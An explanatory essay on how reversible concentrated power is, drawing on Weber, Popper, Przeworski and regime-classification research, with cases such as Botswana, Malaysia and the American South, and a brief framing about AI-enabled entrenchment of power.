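# Degrees of reversibility and the point of no return for concentrated power

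## What does it mean to say that concentrated power can be undone?

Concentrated power is power over many people held by one person or a small group. Its reversibility is the degree to which other people can take it away. A British prime minister who loses a general election usually leaves office within days. Other rulers have lost power only after a civil war or a foreign invasion, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a future ruler whom nobody could remove. These cases differ so much that saying only "this power can be undone" conveys very little.

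Historians and political scientists have documented many rulers losing power, and most of what we can say about the milder cases is based on that record. Claims about permanent power rest on argument instead, because no finite period of history could show that power will last forever.

### Power, rulers and regimes

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees. It can rest on money, soldiers or charm as well as on holding office. Weber found this concept very broad, since almost any personal quality or circumstance can let someone impose his will. He added a narrower one, *Herrschaft* or "imperative control", which he defined as the probability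 that a given group of people will obey a given command. A bank that can dictate terms to other banks has power over them, but it has imperative control only if it can give them orders and expect obedience.

Controlling many people normally takes a staff of officials, soldiers or followers who reliably carry out orders. A ruler is the person or small group who heads this staff. A regime consists of the group that holds power and the rules it uses to pick its leaders. It can outlast any one ruler, as the Soviet regime did when it continued for 38 years after Stalin's death.

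Two researchers on AI governance, Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, build on Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They then define an extreme case, which has three components:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).
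- That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Repressive regimes already do severe harm, as Stead and Hobbs note, so much depends on the last component, which is loosely worded. They explain it as power that others "cannot easily" contest or override, which is a much weaker requirement. Many twentieth-century dictators were not easy to contest. The stronger wording covers only permanent or nearly permanent power, while the weaker one might also cover a regime that falls to a civil war after thirty years.

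### Three grades, with a gap

A rough scale with three grades keeps these readings apart.

- Power is reversible by ordinary politics when elections, votes in parliament, courts or similar procedures can remove or overrule the people who hold it, without violence. In July 1945 British voters turned out Winston Churchill's government within three months of victory in Europe, and he resigned on the day the results came in.
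- Power is reversible only by force when civil war and outside conquest are the only routes left with a real chance of success. American slaveholders' power over the people they enslaved is the usual illustration. The law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, cite it as a constitutional arrangement that took "a bloody civil war to eradicate".
- Power is irreversible when no route left has more than a negligible chance of success, at any cost, over the period considered. The illustration here has to be hypothetical: a ruler whose loyal AI systems do the work of the army, the police and the civil service, so that no human refusal to obey would make any difference.

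The sociologist Paul Starr, talking to DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, described ordinary politics as "the politics of reversible policies". A budget goes up under one administration and down under the next, and losing is bearable because the loser can try again. Wolfe similarly says in *The Eternal Power Elite* that under normal democratic conditions, a win does not vanquish the other side so long as everyone follows the agreed rules.

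The scale has an obvious gap between ordinary politics and war, because a ruler can fall without an official election defeat, a civil war or a conquest. In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, claimed victory in an election he had rigged. Part of the army mutinied, enormous crowds in Manila shielded the mutineers, and within days Marcos flew into exile.

Mass protest, bloodless coups and unfair elections that the incumbent somehow loses all belong in this middle ground. A fourth grade would not help much, because these cases have little in common: a coup leaves the decision to a few officers, and a mass protest needs a large part of the population. It seems better to call them intermediate cases and look at each route separately. (The philosopher Karl Popper drew his line at bloodshed, which would put some of them on the same side as elections.)

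### Five questions behind the word "reversible"

Even with the grades, a claim that some power is reversible has no definite meaning until the person making it specifies what they want to undo, who would undo it, by what means, within what time, and with how much expense and harm. Dating a point of no return, the last moment at which a reversal still has a stated chance of success, requires the same five details.

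Undoing concentrated power might mean removing a ruler, ending a regime, repealing a single law or changing a distribution of wealth. Stalin's death removed a ruler but left the regime in place.

It matters who would undo concentrated power, because a ruler can be safe from the population but vulnerable to his own officials. Weber described rule so secure that it can drop even the pretence of legitimacy, because the chief and his staff share an interest against helpless subjects. He added that even then, the grounds on which the staff obey the chief matter a great deal. Stead and Hobbs write that heads of state have historically had to keep the support of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could mount a leadership challenge or a coup. The challenger's skill also matters. Starr remarked to DiMaggio that an institution looks entrenched in law only while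 no determined opponent is trying to undermine it.

Whether concentrated power can be undone depends partly on the period considered. Perhaps only an invasion would remove a seventy-five-year-old dictator with a loyal army in the next two years, but death will remove him within forty. Stead and Hobbs count the death of leaders among the frequent historical causes of leadership change, though we can't infer from a dictator's death how long his regime will last.

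People most often misunderstand each other when removing a ruler is possible but would require great sacrifice. Suppose a neighbouring state could topple a dictator, but a million people would die. The dictator's power is not irreversible in the strict sense, because the dictator could be removed. But someone who calls it irreversible may mean that nobody would accept that many deaths.

The grades cover the remaining question, which is about means. Once someone has settled the other four questions, the grade indicates the mildest means that still has a real chance of working.

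The grade of reversibility can depend on exactly what is to be undone. American slavery was reversible by ordinary politics in the Northern states but only by force in the South. In the decades after independence, Northern citizens and their legislatures ended slavery in their own states. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780 and other Northern states followed; Starr traces abolition there to the principles in the country's founding documents. Money was part of the reason the South was different. By 1860, according to Starr, investment in slaves exceeded all American investment in railroads and manufacturing, and Southern slave owners felt they needed power at the national level to protect it.

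Every historical example of this kind is hard to grade, because a grade is a judgement about which routes were open at a given moment, and the route people actually took is only evidence for it. The Civil War shows that force was enough to end slavery, but "reversible only by force" also means that nothing milder would ever have worked, which the war does not show. DiMaggio asked Starr whether slavery might have been more deeply entrenched had the South defended it only where it already existed, instead of trying to extend it. Starr thought this was certainly possible. There might then have been no war in 1861, and nobody knows whether legislation would have ended Southern slavery by 1900, by 1930, or later still.

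### Removing a ruler and restoring what was lost

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows. The word "irreversible" can therefore distinguish some events from others only if it refers to how hard it is to restore something close enough to the earlier state, including cases where no amount of effort or money would be enough.

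Sunstein distinguishes two things people may mean by irreversibility: the loss of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while the future is uncertain, and the loss of something unique that nothing else can replace. Fair elections have option value even for voters who like the present government, because they may change their minds about it. When a government kills people, the loss is of the second kind. Sunstein's later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), adds that an attempt to restore the earlier state may be possible but not enough, or outsiders may never be able to tell whether it is enough.

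Removing a ruler does not by itself restore what people lost under that ruler. The grades measure only removal. Union victory ended slavery, but it did not give freed people back the years they had spent enslaved or the families that owners had split up by sale.

Even the removal was less complete than it looked in 1865. Levinson and Sachs recount how Southern Democrats used force, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to disfranchise virtually all black voters after the end of Reconstruction, the federal attempt to remake the South after the war. This kept white majorities in control of Southern government into the 1960s. Court rulings, federal legislation and a mass protest movement then broke much of that system without a second civil war. Slavery and the white monopoly of political power that followed it therefore get different grades of reversibility, although many of the same families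 held power under both.

It also follows that a government can do serious damage even if its power is graded as easy to undo. For example, it can start a war before an election in which voters may be able to remove it.

### Entrenchment that people want

Even if irreversible power is frightening, the literature on political entrenchment gives good reasons to doubt that everything hard to change in politics is a step towards it.

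Levinson and Sachs define entrenchment, in the most general sense, as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would (or should) be. Persistence alone does not prove entrenchment. Laws against homicide have lasted a very long time because nearly everybody wants them, and a party may keep winning because voters like it.

Identifying entrenchment therefore requires a baseline, and Levinson and Sachs find two in common use. Under the first, an arrangement is entrenched if it is harder to change than it would be through a process that follows the majority more closely. Under the second, it is entrenched if it is harder to change now than it was to create. The two can give different results. Amending the United States Constitution takes supermajorities, so it is entrenched compared with an ordinary statute, but adopting it also took supermajorities, so it may not be entrenched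 under the second baseline.

Comparing how hard it is to remove a ruler with how hard it was for the ruler to take power seems a poor guide to entrenchment. By that test, a general who needed a civil war to take power, and whom only another civil war could remove, would not count as entrenched at all.

Legal rules are only one way to make power or policy hard to reverse. In 2011, without changing any election rule, Wisconsin's Republican legislature cut back collective bargaining for public-sector unions, which generally supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to make Social Security, the American public pension, politically impossible to repeal, and the programme created beneficiaries who were ready to defend it. Levinson and Sachs observe that dictators can also imprison or shoot their opponents.

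The same techniques protect things most people are glad to have. Starr told DiMaggio that he uses "entrenchment" as a neutral word, which covers the rule of law and Social Security as well as aristocratic privilege. He means that something is hard to reverse, but not necessarily permanent. *Entrenchment* (Starr, 2019) is largely about foundations of society that became hard to reverse but were still sometimes overturned.

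Levinson and Sachs give the usual reasons for wanting such barriers. They let a society commit itself to a good policy that it might otherwise sacrifice to short-term interests, as with independent central banks, and they prevent repeated fights over the basic rules. For example, the rule that an American president must face the voters every four years is very hard to change, which keeps presidents fairly easy to remove. Independent courts work in a similar way, since judges whom the government cannot dismiss are free to rule against it.

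Levinson and Sachs doubt that entrenchment can be neatly divided into good entrenched procedures and bad entrenched people and policies, because procedures also favour some outcomes over others. One such procedure gives every state two senators, and they think Americans would be unlikely to choose it again if they were starting from scratch. Insulating an institution from voters can also serve whoever gains control of it. Starr describes established groups that fear losing their position and so take control of institutions partly shielded from elections.

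Levinson and Sachs doubt that the concept has clear boundaries, because almost every political decision narrows the choices of later governments. They want costs and benefits assessed case by case.

That seems right about entrenchment in general. For concentrated power, we can at least ask a more definite question about each barrier, namely whether it keeps open or closes a route for removing whoever holds power. Closing the peaceful routes does not remove the pressure for change. In *Book Review*, Saint-Paul (2022) reviews Starr's book and describes how the balance of power in a society can shift while entrenched arrangements stay in place, and how the resulting crises sometimes degenerate into violent conflict.

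## Why treat removal without bloodshed as the dividing line?

Karl Popper, who distinguished governments by whether they can be removed without bloodshed, was mainly a philosopher of science. He turned to politics in the late 1930s while teaching in New Zealand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called the two works he wrote there his "war effort". In the longer one, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that political philosophers since Plato had started from the wrong question. They asked who should rule, and answered that it should be the wisest, the people, or the workers. None of these answers helps much if the chosen rulers turn out to be bad.

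Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an essay for The Economist, proposed asking how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence". He thought modern democracies had found the simplest solution, which is to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He based his case for democracy on how bad dictatorship is, not on a claim that majorities are usually right. He pointed out that even the Athenians knew a popular vote could give a leader tyrannical powers.

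Karl Popper's *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 essay for Der Spiegel, sorts all states into two kinds, according to whether people can get rid of the government without bloodshed. The name of the system does not matter. Britain and Denmark pass this test although they are monarchies, while communist East Germany failed it despite calling itself the German Democratic Republic. The economist Ludwig von Mises made a similar point in a book from the 1920s, now available from the Mises Institute as *Liberalism*. He argued that where elections work, nobody needs a civil war to change the government.

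Popper also expected people to be governed better when they can remove their government without bloodshed. The threat of removal gives a government a strong incentive to keep them content, and it loses that incentive once it knows they cannot easily oust it. *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?* (Buráň, 2025) quotes Popper's objections to relying on a dictator's kindness instead. Even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether his measures work, because authoritarian rule has to discourage criticism. He can also take back whatever he gives, since nobody has the power to claim it as a right.

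Much of both essays is an attack on proportional representation, the system that gives each party seats in proportion to its votes. Popper complained that a party can lose its majority but remain the largest and keep governing with the help of a small partner. West Germany gives him some support, since no federal election there replaced a whole government until 1998, after reunification. Parliament did remove Chancellor Helmut Schmidt without bloodshed in 1982, when a small party changed sides, but Popper disliked that kind of removal too because the voters had not decided it. So he wanted more than an absence of bloodshed, and states that pass his test can still differ a good deal in how easily voters can dismiss a government.

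### Why a defeated government leaves

Neither essay explains why a government that commands the army would leave office just because it lost a vote. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) treats this as the central puzzle in the work of the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who once defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections.

Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), imagines that a coin toss, possibly with a biased coin, decides whether the incumbents stay or leave. The winners take the larger share of what there is to divide and must toss the coin again when their term ends. Governing well does not improve a ruler's chances in a lottery, so Popper's incentive to govern well disappears. Przeworski argues that the losers may accept the result anyway. They might gain more today by rebelling, but if they have a good enough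 chance of winning later, and winning is worth enough, they do better by waiting.

Przeworski states the condition generally: each side must expect more from continuing with democracy than from violent conflict. A simplified version of the loser's choice, which is not his own formula, makes it possible to put numbers in. The loser complies if

d·p·W ≥ q·W − C

Here W is the value of holding office, p is the loser's chance of winning next time, and d is a discount for having to wait. The loser's chance of winning a fight is q, and C is the losses a fight would bring. Suppose W = 100, d = 0.9, p = 0.4, q = 0.6 and C = 30. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, and fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, so the loser complies. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these numbers.

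| Change | Value of waiting | Value of fighting | Loser's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 | 30 | Complies |
| Chance of winning next time falls to 0.2 | 18 | 30 | Fights |
| Cost of fighting falls to 10 | 36 | 50 | Fights |
| Value of office rises to 200 | 72 | 90 | Fights |

With the starting numbers, the loser needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning next time. The last row is a reason to limit what a government may do to its opponents, because the more a winner can take, the less the damage from a war deters the loser. The formula leaves out a lot, including every election after the next one and whatever the loser keeps in the meantime, so it is useful only for seeing the direction of each change's effect.

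The American election of 1860 looks like a case where the losing side had little chance of winning again. Abraham Lincoln won without carrying a single slave state, and Southern slave owners could reasonably conclude that they might never again choose a president. Seven states seceded before he took office, and a civil war followed even though the country had a peaceful procedure for changing its government and had just used it.

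The inequality also holds in a less welcome case, where the loser has no chance of winning an election and only a 0.2 chance of winning a fight that costs 30. Waiting is worth nothing and fighting is worth minus 10, so the loser stays quiet. People who submit peacefully may therefore expect a turn in power, or they may only expect to lose a fight.

A winner also has less reason to hold the next election when opponents have no hope of winning. Przeworski argues that winners keep to the rules partly because cheating would provoke violent resistance. He describes voting as "flexing muscles" because the count gives both sides a rough idea of who would win a war. He adds that the count no longer shows this once war becomes professional and technical, because force then no longer depends on numbers. Rulers can still learn from votes who would mutiny and over what, which a dictator needs secret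 police to find out.

Przeworski argues that even if rulers could guess the outcome of a war, dividing everything in proportion to each side's strength couldn't replace elections. No agreement can cover every situation that will come up, so somebody has to decide the rest. A permanent ruler would use those decisions to weaken the other parties until they could no longer enforce the agreement. Taking turns in power prevents this. This is a good argument against trusting any bargain with a dictator, however fair its initial terms.

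Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, doubt that a threat of popular rebellion is needed to make a leader leave office after losing an election. In their model, insiders might stage a coup against the leader. Some benefits of leading a country cannot be shared, so the leader uses elections to offer the insiders a chance at the job itself. A leader who loses can stay on by force, but voters take this as a sign of his character and never elect him again. He can then no longer use elections to dissuade the insiders from a coup, and that prospect may be enough to make him leave. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi report that the model fits several patterns in the data on democratisation. In the model, though, someone can always overthrow the leader.

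Przeworski accepts that elections are not enough by themselves. In the data he had in the 1990s, democracies with an income per head under $1,000 (in 1985 prices) had an expected lifespan of about eight years, while none had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina's in 1976, which was $6,055. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, which fits the idea that losers are more dangerous when they see no way back. Outside rich countries, peaceful removal has often broken down. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counted 555 elections in which power changed hands and 320 coups since the Second World War.

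### The revolutions of 1989

Two years after Popper named East Germany as a state that fails his test, its rulers lost power almost without bloodshed. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, past a large force of police and soldiers who did not attack them. The party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and East Germans voted in a free election the following March. In Czechoslovakia, police beat student demonstrators in Prague on 17 November. Huge crowds and a general strike followed, and by the end of December the dissident playwright Václav Havel was president.

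Read literally, the 1987 wording is too broad. It would make East Germany a democracy, at least in its last months, because its government could evidently be removed without bloodshed. Yet in February 1989 border guards shot dead a twenty-year-old man, Chris Gueffroy, as he tried to cross the Berlin Wall, and in May the authorities claimed almost 99 per cent support for the official list in local elections. Soviet troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953 and led the invasion that ended the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968. The protesters of 1989 succeeded in part because the Soviet government had decided not to intervene again, a decision they had no control over.

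Popper's other formulations avoid the problem. In *The Open Society*, as Buráň quotes it, democracy is a set of institutions, above all general elections, through which the ruled can dismiss their rulers. In the Economist essay, it is a rule of law. So the criterion has to concern a standing procedure that people know about beforehand and can use again. This also fits the argument about incentives, because a government that expects to face the voters in two years has a reason to please them now. A dictator may fear an uprising and hand out favours to prevent one, but he can choose whom to favour and stop when the danger passes.

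East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1989 are intermediate cases on the scale of reversibility. Popper's line correctly classes both as dictatorships based on their institutions, but that doesn't mean only a war could have removed their rulers. Judging how often protest succeeds against such governments requires evidence about protest.

In a passage Buráň cites, Popper allows violent revolution against a tyranny that leaves no other option, provided the revolution's only aim is to establish democracy. He thought a revolution that attempts more is at least as likely to produce another tyranny as to achieve its goals.

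### Majorities and officials

A government that voters can dismiss may still treat some of them very badly. Popper gives the example of a majority of people under six feet tall who make everyone over six feet pay all the taxes (quoted in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force*, 2010). He concluded that rulers who do not protect the minority's chance to work for peaceful change are tyrants, even if a majority elected them.

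This condition is weaker than it looks, because a minority may be free to campaign and still have no prospect of winning. In Northern Ireland, the Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972. Catholics could vote, but most voters were Protestant unionists, and Catholics faced discrimination in housing and public jobs. In terms of the inequality, Catholics' chance of winning the next election was close to zero for fifty years. Serious violence had begun by 1969.

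Buráň thinks Popper had the materials for a better answer. He reads Popper as a civic republican like the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could change his mind. By this standard a majority can dominate a minority just as a king can, so elections need support from courts, ombudsmen and other ways for ordinary citizens to challenge decisions. Popper did write that he had no wish to live at the mercy of anyone with "the larger fists or the bigger guns". But Buráň admits that Popper often used "freedom" in the ordinary sense of being left alone, and never separated the two ideas as Pettit does.

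The republican reading makes Popper's theory more humane but harder to apply. We can usually tell whether a country has a working procedure for dismissing its government, but it is much harder to tell whether every citizen can effectively challenge every decision. Przeworski keeps the definition of democracy narrow for a related reason. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* separates democracy as a method for handling conflicts from democracy as the embodiment of everything people value, and counts a regime as democratic if people are free to choose and remove governments. It seems best to use the narrow test for reversibility and to judge oppression separately.

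Voters might also use the procedure to bring in rulers who will abolish it. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises a version of this worry, that voters may remove the people who believe in democracy. Popper argued in 1988 that no majority, however large, should have the right to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. But somebody has to enforce that limit. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by more than the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler make laws without it, with the Communist deputies shut out and stormtroopers in the building.

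Officials pose a different difficulty, because many of them stay when governments change. Popper conceded that holding them accountable is difficult, if not impossible. J. Edgar Hoover ran what became the Federal Bureau of Investigation from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents. Any of them could legally have dismissed him, but he kept files on politicians and none of them did. Pettit, whom Buráň quotes, replies that unelected officials can still be under popular control if elected authorities appoint them and other bodies check them. That is true of many officials, but Hoover's case suggests looking at whether anyone would dare to dismiss them.

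### Costs other than bloodshed

In *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, Sam Kuypers (2026) proposes extending Popper's criterion so that good political systems minimise the whole cost of replacing bad rulers and other decision-makers, not only the violence. The extended criterion can distinguish between states that pass Popper's test. In Britain, a simple majority of the House of Commons can bring down the government. Removing an American president before the end of a term takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which has never convicted one.

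Some of Kuypers's examples, however, are about leaving a power-holder rather than removing one. He praises competitive industries because customers can switch suppliers and workers can change employers. People who leave a bad ruler escape his power, but he keeps it over everyone who stays. It is also not clear that the easiest removal is best. Przeworski found democracies most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years.

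It seems sensible to compare democracies by everything it takes to remove a government. But there is still a good case for using bloodshed to separate democracy from dictatorship. Nothing can compensate the dead, and once the two sides start shooting, the outcome depends on who has more force, whatever the voters wanted.

The threat of violence can also affect an election in which nobody dies. Bas and Stone's *Probabilistic Democracy* defines a democratic government as one whose leader steps down after losing a competitive election, and estimates how likely leaders are to do so. It finds that voters often re-elect leaders because they fear the conflict that might follow a defeat. If voters think the incumbent is like the loser in the table whose fight would cost only 10, keeping him in office may be the safer choice. He then wins repeatedly without bloodshed, although the voters would have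 preferred to remove him.

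## Can we know that rulers could lose if they never have?

The Botswana Democratic Party won every general election in Botswana from independence in 1966 until 2024. For most of that time, its record had two reasonable explanations. Voters may have liked the party, and it would have left office if they had turned against it. Or it may have held elections only because it was sure of winning, and would have cancelled or ignored any that it lost. Both explanations fit an unbroken series of victories, so the victories alone could not show whether ordinary politics could remove the government.

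This problem arises in many countries, because dictatorships often hold elections. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010) report in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* that regimes they classify as dictatorships held 728 of the 1,457 legislative elections and 268 of the 489 presidential elections between 1946 and 1996.

### The alternation rule

Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996), in *Classifying Political Regimes*, proposed the best-known solution. The group, which included Przeworski, sorted 141 countries into democracies and dictatorships for every year from 1950 (or independence) to 1990. In their definition, a democracy fills its main government offices through contested elections, and an election is contested if the opposition has some chance of winning office. They look for three marks of contestation:

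- **Uncertainty beforehand.** Someone in the government could lose. Argentina banned its largest party from the 1963 election, but Arturo Illia won the presidency with only about a quarter of the vote and might well have lost. Mexico banned no party at the time Alvarez and colleagues were writing, yet they thought its ruling party was certain to win.
- **The winner takes office.** Alvarez and colleagues cite a Salvadoran decree of 1929 that announced a free election and stationed soldiers at the polling places "in case the Opposition wins".
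- **Repetition.** Whoever wins cannot use the office to stop the losers from competing and winning next time.

We can't observe a chance of losing that never came about. Alvarez and colleagues therefore replaced the three marks with four rules about events that anyone can check. A regime has to pass all of them to count as a democracy in a given year:

1. Voters elect the chief executive, either directly or through a body that they elected.
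2. Voters elect the legislature.
3. More than one party competes. A regime also fails this rule if the incumbents go on to abolish competition, or unconstitutionally close the legislature and rewrite the electoral rules in their own favour. It then fails for the earlier years of their time in office too.
4. There has been an alternation, which means that an election replaced the incumbent under the same rules that had brought the incumbent to office.

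The fourth rule applies only to regimes that pass the other three and whose incumbents either have held office through elections for more than two terms or first took office without an election. Such a regime counts as a dictatorship if its incumbents have never lost an election, either to date or before they were overthrown.

Alvarez and colleagues knew that their classification would mislabel some real democracies as dictatorships. They preferred that mistake to labeling dictatorships as democracies because they had concluded from the histories they read that many politicians hope to rule forever with the voters' consent, and will use force if they lose it.

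They also gave a statistical argument. Governments that lost office through an election had almost always held less than two-thirds of the seats. They calculated that the chance of an alternation is only 12.1 per cent when the incumbents hold more than two-thirds, so they expected the rule to be right about seven times in eight. But the calculation measures how seldom dominant parties lose, not whether they would leave office if they lost, which is what the rule is supposed to detect. A popular party that fully respected elections would also hold most of the seats and seldom lose.

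### Malaysia, Japan, Mexico and Botswana

Cheibub and colleagues extended the classification to 199 countries and through 2008. For parties that win for decades, they assume that what a government does in one crisis shows what it would have done at other times.

Malaysia held three multiparty elections between independence in 1957 and 1969. The governing coalition won an absolute majority of the vote in the first two but not in the third. The government then declared a state of emergency, closed parliament, passed a harsh security law and changed the constitution. After parliament reopened in 1971, the coalition kept winning. Cheibub and colleagues code Malaysia as a dictatorship because they think these actions show that the incumbents would hold elections only while they were sure to win. But the coalition still had most of the seats in 1969, so its reaction does not directly show what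 it would have done after a defeat. Deadly race riots had also broken out in Kuala Lumpur three days after the vote, which may partly explain the emergency.

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 until 1993, when it lost its majority and let its opponents take office. Cheibub and colleagues therefore code Japan as a democracy, assuming the party would have left just as peacefully if it had lost in 1960 or 1975. Alvarez and colleagues admitted that such reasoning requires "a leap of inference". The party might have refused to leave if it had lost thirty years earlier.

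Cheibub and colleagues count a ruling party's earlier governments as democratic if it later loses peacefully, but only as far back as the broad electoral rules stayed the same: who votes, who counts the votes, and how. In Mexico, the party later known as the PRI came to power in the 1920s and lost the presidency to Vicente Fox in 2000. In 1996 it had agreed with two opposition parties to give up its control of the institute that ran elections. The outgoing president, Ernesto Zedillo, had won in 1994 under the old arrangement, so under this rule Mexico's democracy begins with Fox and all of the PRI's years remain classified as undemocratic.

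By 2010, nothing had happened in Botswana to settle whether its ruling party would give up power if it lost. Most analysts considered the country's eight elections since independence free and fair, and the party had won all of them by wide margins. It had never lost and left office, as the Japanese party did, or closed parliament, as the Malaysian government did. Cheibub and colleagues code Botswana as a dictatorship but add a "Type II" flag to show that it may be a democracy, so that other researchers can recode it or leave it out. (Confusingly, the 1996 paper uses "Type II error" for the opposite mistake, counting a dictatorship as a democracy.) Cheibub and colleagues hold that every regime is either a democracy or a dictatorship, so the flag means that nobody can yet tell which one Botswana is, not that it is half-democratic.

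Such cases are fairly common. In the 1996 data, 389 of 4,730 country-years (about 8 per cent) counted as dictatorship only because of the alternation rule. The share rose to 11.9 per cent in the 2010 data, mostly because incumbents kept winning in former Soviet countries such as Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Botswana and Belarus were both classified this way, although few people who knew both countries would have thought their rulers equally likely to accept defeat.

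### What eight straight wins are worth

A probability can express this difference better than a yes-or-no code. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a government is willing or unwilling to leave after a defeat. A willing government has a chance p of losing each election. An unwilling government always appears to win, because it can quietly arrange the result. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a government with eight straight wins is willing to leave is

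(1 − p)⁸ / [(1 − p)⁸ + 1]

| Chance that a willing government loses each election | Chance that it wins eight in a row | Probability, after eight wins, that the government is willing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% | 14% |
| 10% | 43% | 30% |
| 5% | 66% | 40% |

If we think that a willing government would lose 40 per cent of the time, eight wins make it almost certain that this one is unwilling. If the ruler is so popular that a willing government would lose only 5 per cent of the time, we learn very little from the wins. Our conclusion therefore depends on how popular we assume the ruler to be, and an election that we don't trust is poor evidence of that. It also depends on our starting odds. Someone who began 80 per cent confident that the government was willing would end up 6 per cent confident in the top row and 73 per cent confident in the bottom row.

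The example also assumes that an unwilling government can always produce a victory without anyone noticing. Malaysia in 1969 suggests that it sometimes can't. If unwilling governments are instead just as popular as willing ones, and can survive a defeat only by doing something conspicuous, like annulling the vote, eight undisturbed wins are equally likely from both. The probability of willingness then stays at 50 per cent however long the series gets. If a willing government would lose 5 per cent of elections, and an unwilling one would have to do something conspicuous in 20 per cent of them, eight undisturbed wins raise the probability of willingness to about 80 per cent.

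How easily a government can cheat unseen therefore matters a great deal. Alvarez and colleagues refused to use judgements about fraud, intimidation and repression because they doubted anyone could make them reliably. This makes their classification easy to reproduce, but it excludes some of the best evidence for distinguishing Botswana from Belarus.

### What happened next in Botswana and Malaysia

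In 2024 the Botswana Democratic Party lost power for the first time. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded at once and cooperated with the handover (Anim 2025, *Botswana's Misunderstood "Miracle"*). Some well-informed observers had been sceptical of Botswana's democracy. A specialist quoted by Alvarez and colleagues wrote in 1988 that it would not be surprising if the party abandoned elections rather than lose them. The political scientist Kenneth Good, whom Botswana expelled for criticising its leaders, called the country authoritarian in a 2008 book, partly because its elections had never changed the government. In nearby Mozambique, the party that had ruled since 1975 stayed in power after an October 2024 election that observers considered a sham.

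Anim argues that Botswana had been democratic all along and that scholars pay too much attention to turnovers. He points to the *kgotla*, the public assemblies where Tswana chiefs traditionally had to answer to their people. He also notes that in 1974, when the ruling party had 85 per cent of the vote, the first president, Seretse Khama, rejected widespread demands to merge all parties into one. Khama's refusal is real evidence about the party's intentions that the alternation rule doesn't count, but it is weaker than it looks because a president with 85 per cent of the vote had little to fear from elections. Anim also describes growing repression under Khama's son Ian, president from 2008 to 2018, and says that Masisi used the intelligence service against rivals. Masisi's concession in 2024 doesn't prove that the party would have conceded in 2014.

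It is also unclear how to revise the earlier coding. If the electoral rules had never changed, Botswana would be recoded as a democracy back to independence because of the defeat in 2024. But in a 1997 referendum, Botswana's voters approved an independent electoral commission and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. These changes affected who votes and who runs the count, and changes of this kind stopped the recoding in Mexico. On a strict reading, Botswana's democracy would begin with the 1999 election, and the thirty years before it would still be coded as a dictatorship. A researcher could reply that the earlier elections were already clean and the changes made no real difference, but the rules were meant to avoid such judgements.

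Malaysia's governing coalition lost a national election for the first time in May 2018. Prime Minister Najib Razak accepted the result, and opposition leader Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister, returned to office. Alvarez and colleagues classified a regime that rewrites the electoral rules and later gives up power under the new rules as a dictatorship until the rewriting and a democracy afterwards. They applied this rule to Brazil, where the last military president handed over to an opponent of the regime. The same rule would reclassify Malaysia from dictatorship to democracy for the years 1971 to 2018, assuming that later changes to the electoral rules were too small to count.

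That is hard to accept. Cheibub and colleagues coded those years as a dictatorship because of what the government did in 1969, and nothing that happened in 2018 changes what it did then. It seems more likely that the coalition's willingness to leave, or its ability to stay, changed at some point in the intervening half-century. (Many political scientists would also object that Malaysian elections were too unfair to count as democratic, whoever won in the end.)

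Najib went to prison for corruption in 2022, so he had a lot to lose by leaving office in 2018. We don't know what alternatives he considered. But reversibility depends only partly on whether a ruler is willing to leave. Even one who badly wants to stay must go if the electoral commission, the army and the police will not help him, and ordinary politics can then reverse his power.

### Growth and the alternation rule

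The alternation rule also distorts research that uses it, because a government's chance of losing depends on how well it performs. Knutsen and Wig (2015), in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type*, examine this problem in research on economic growth. Voters tend to re-elect governments that deliver growth, so a young democracy with a booming economy may go years without an alternation, during which the rule classes it as a dictatorship.

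An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Two young democracies grow at 5 per cent a year, two others grow at 1 per cent, and two dictatorships grow at 2 per cent. The democracies average 3 per cent, so they outperform the dictatorships. But if the two fast-growing democracies keep re-electing their governments, the rule classifies them as dictatorships. The remaining democracies then average 1 per cent and the supposed dictatorships 3.5 per cent, so democracy appears to harm growth.

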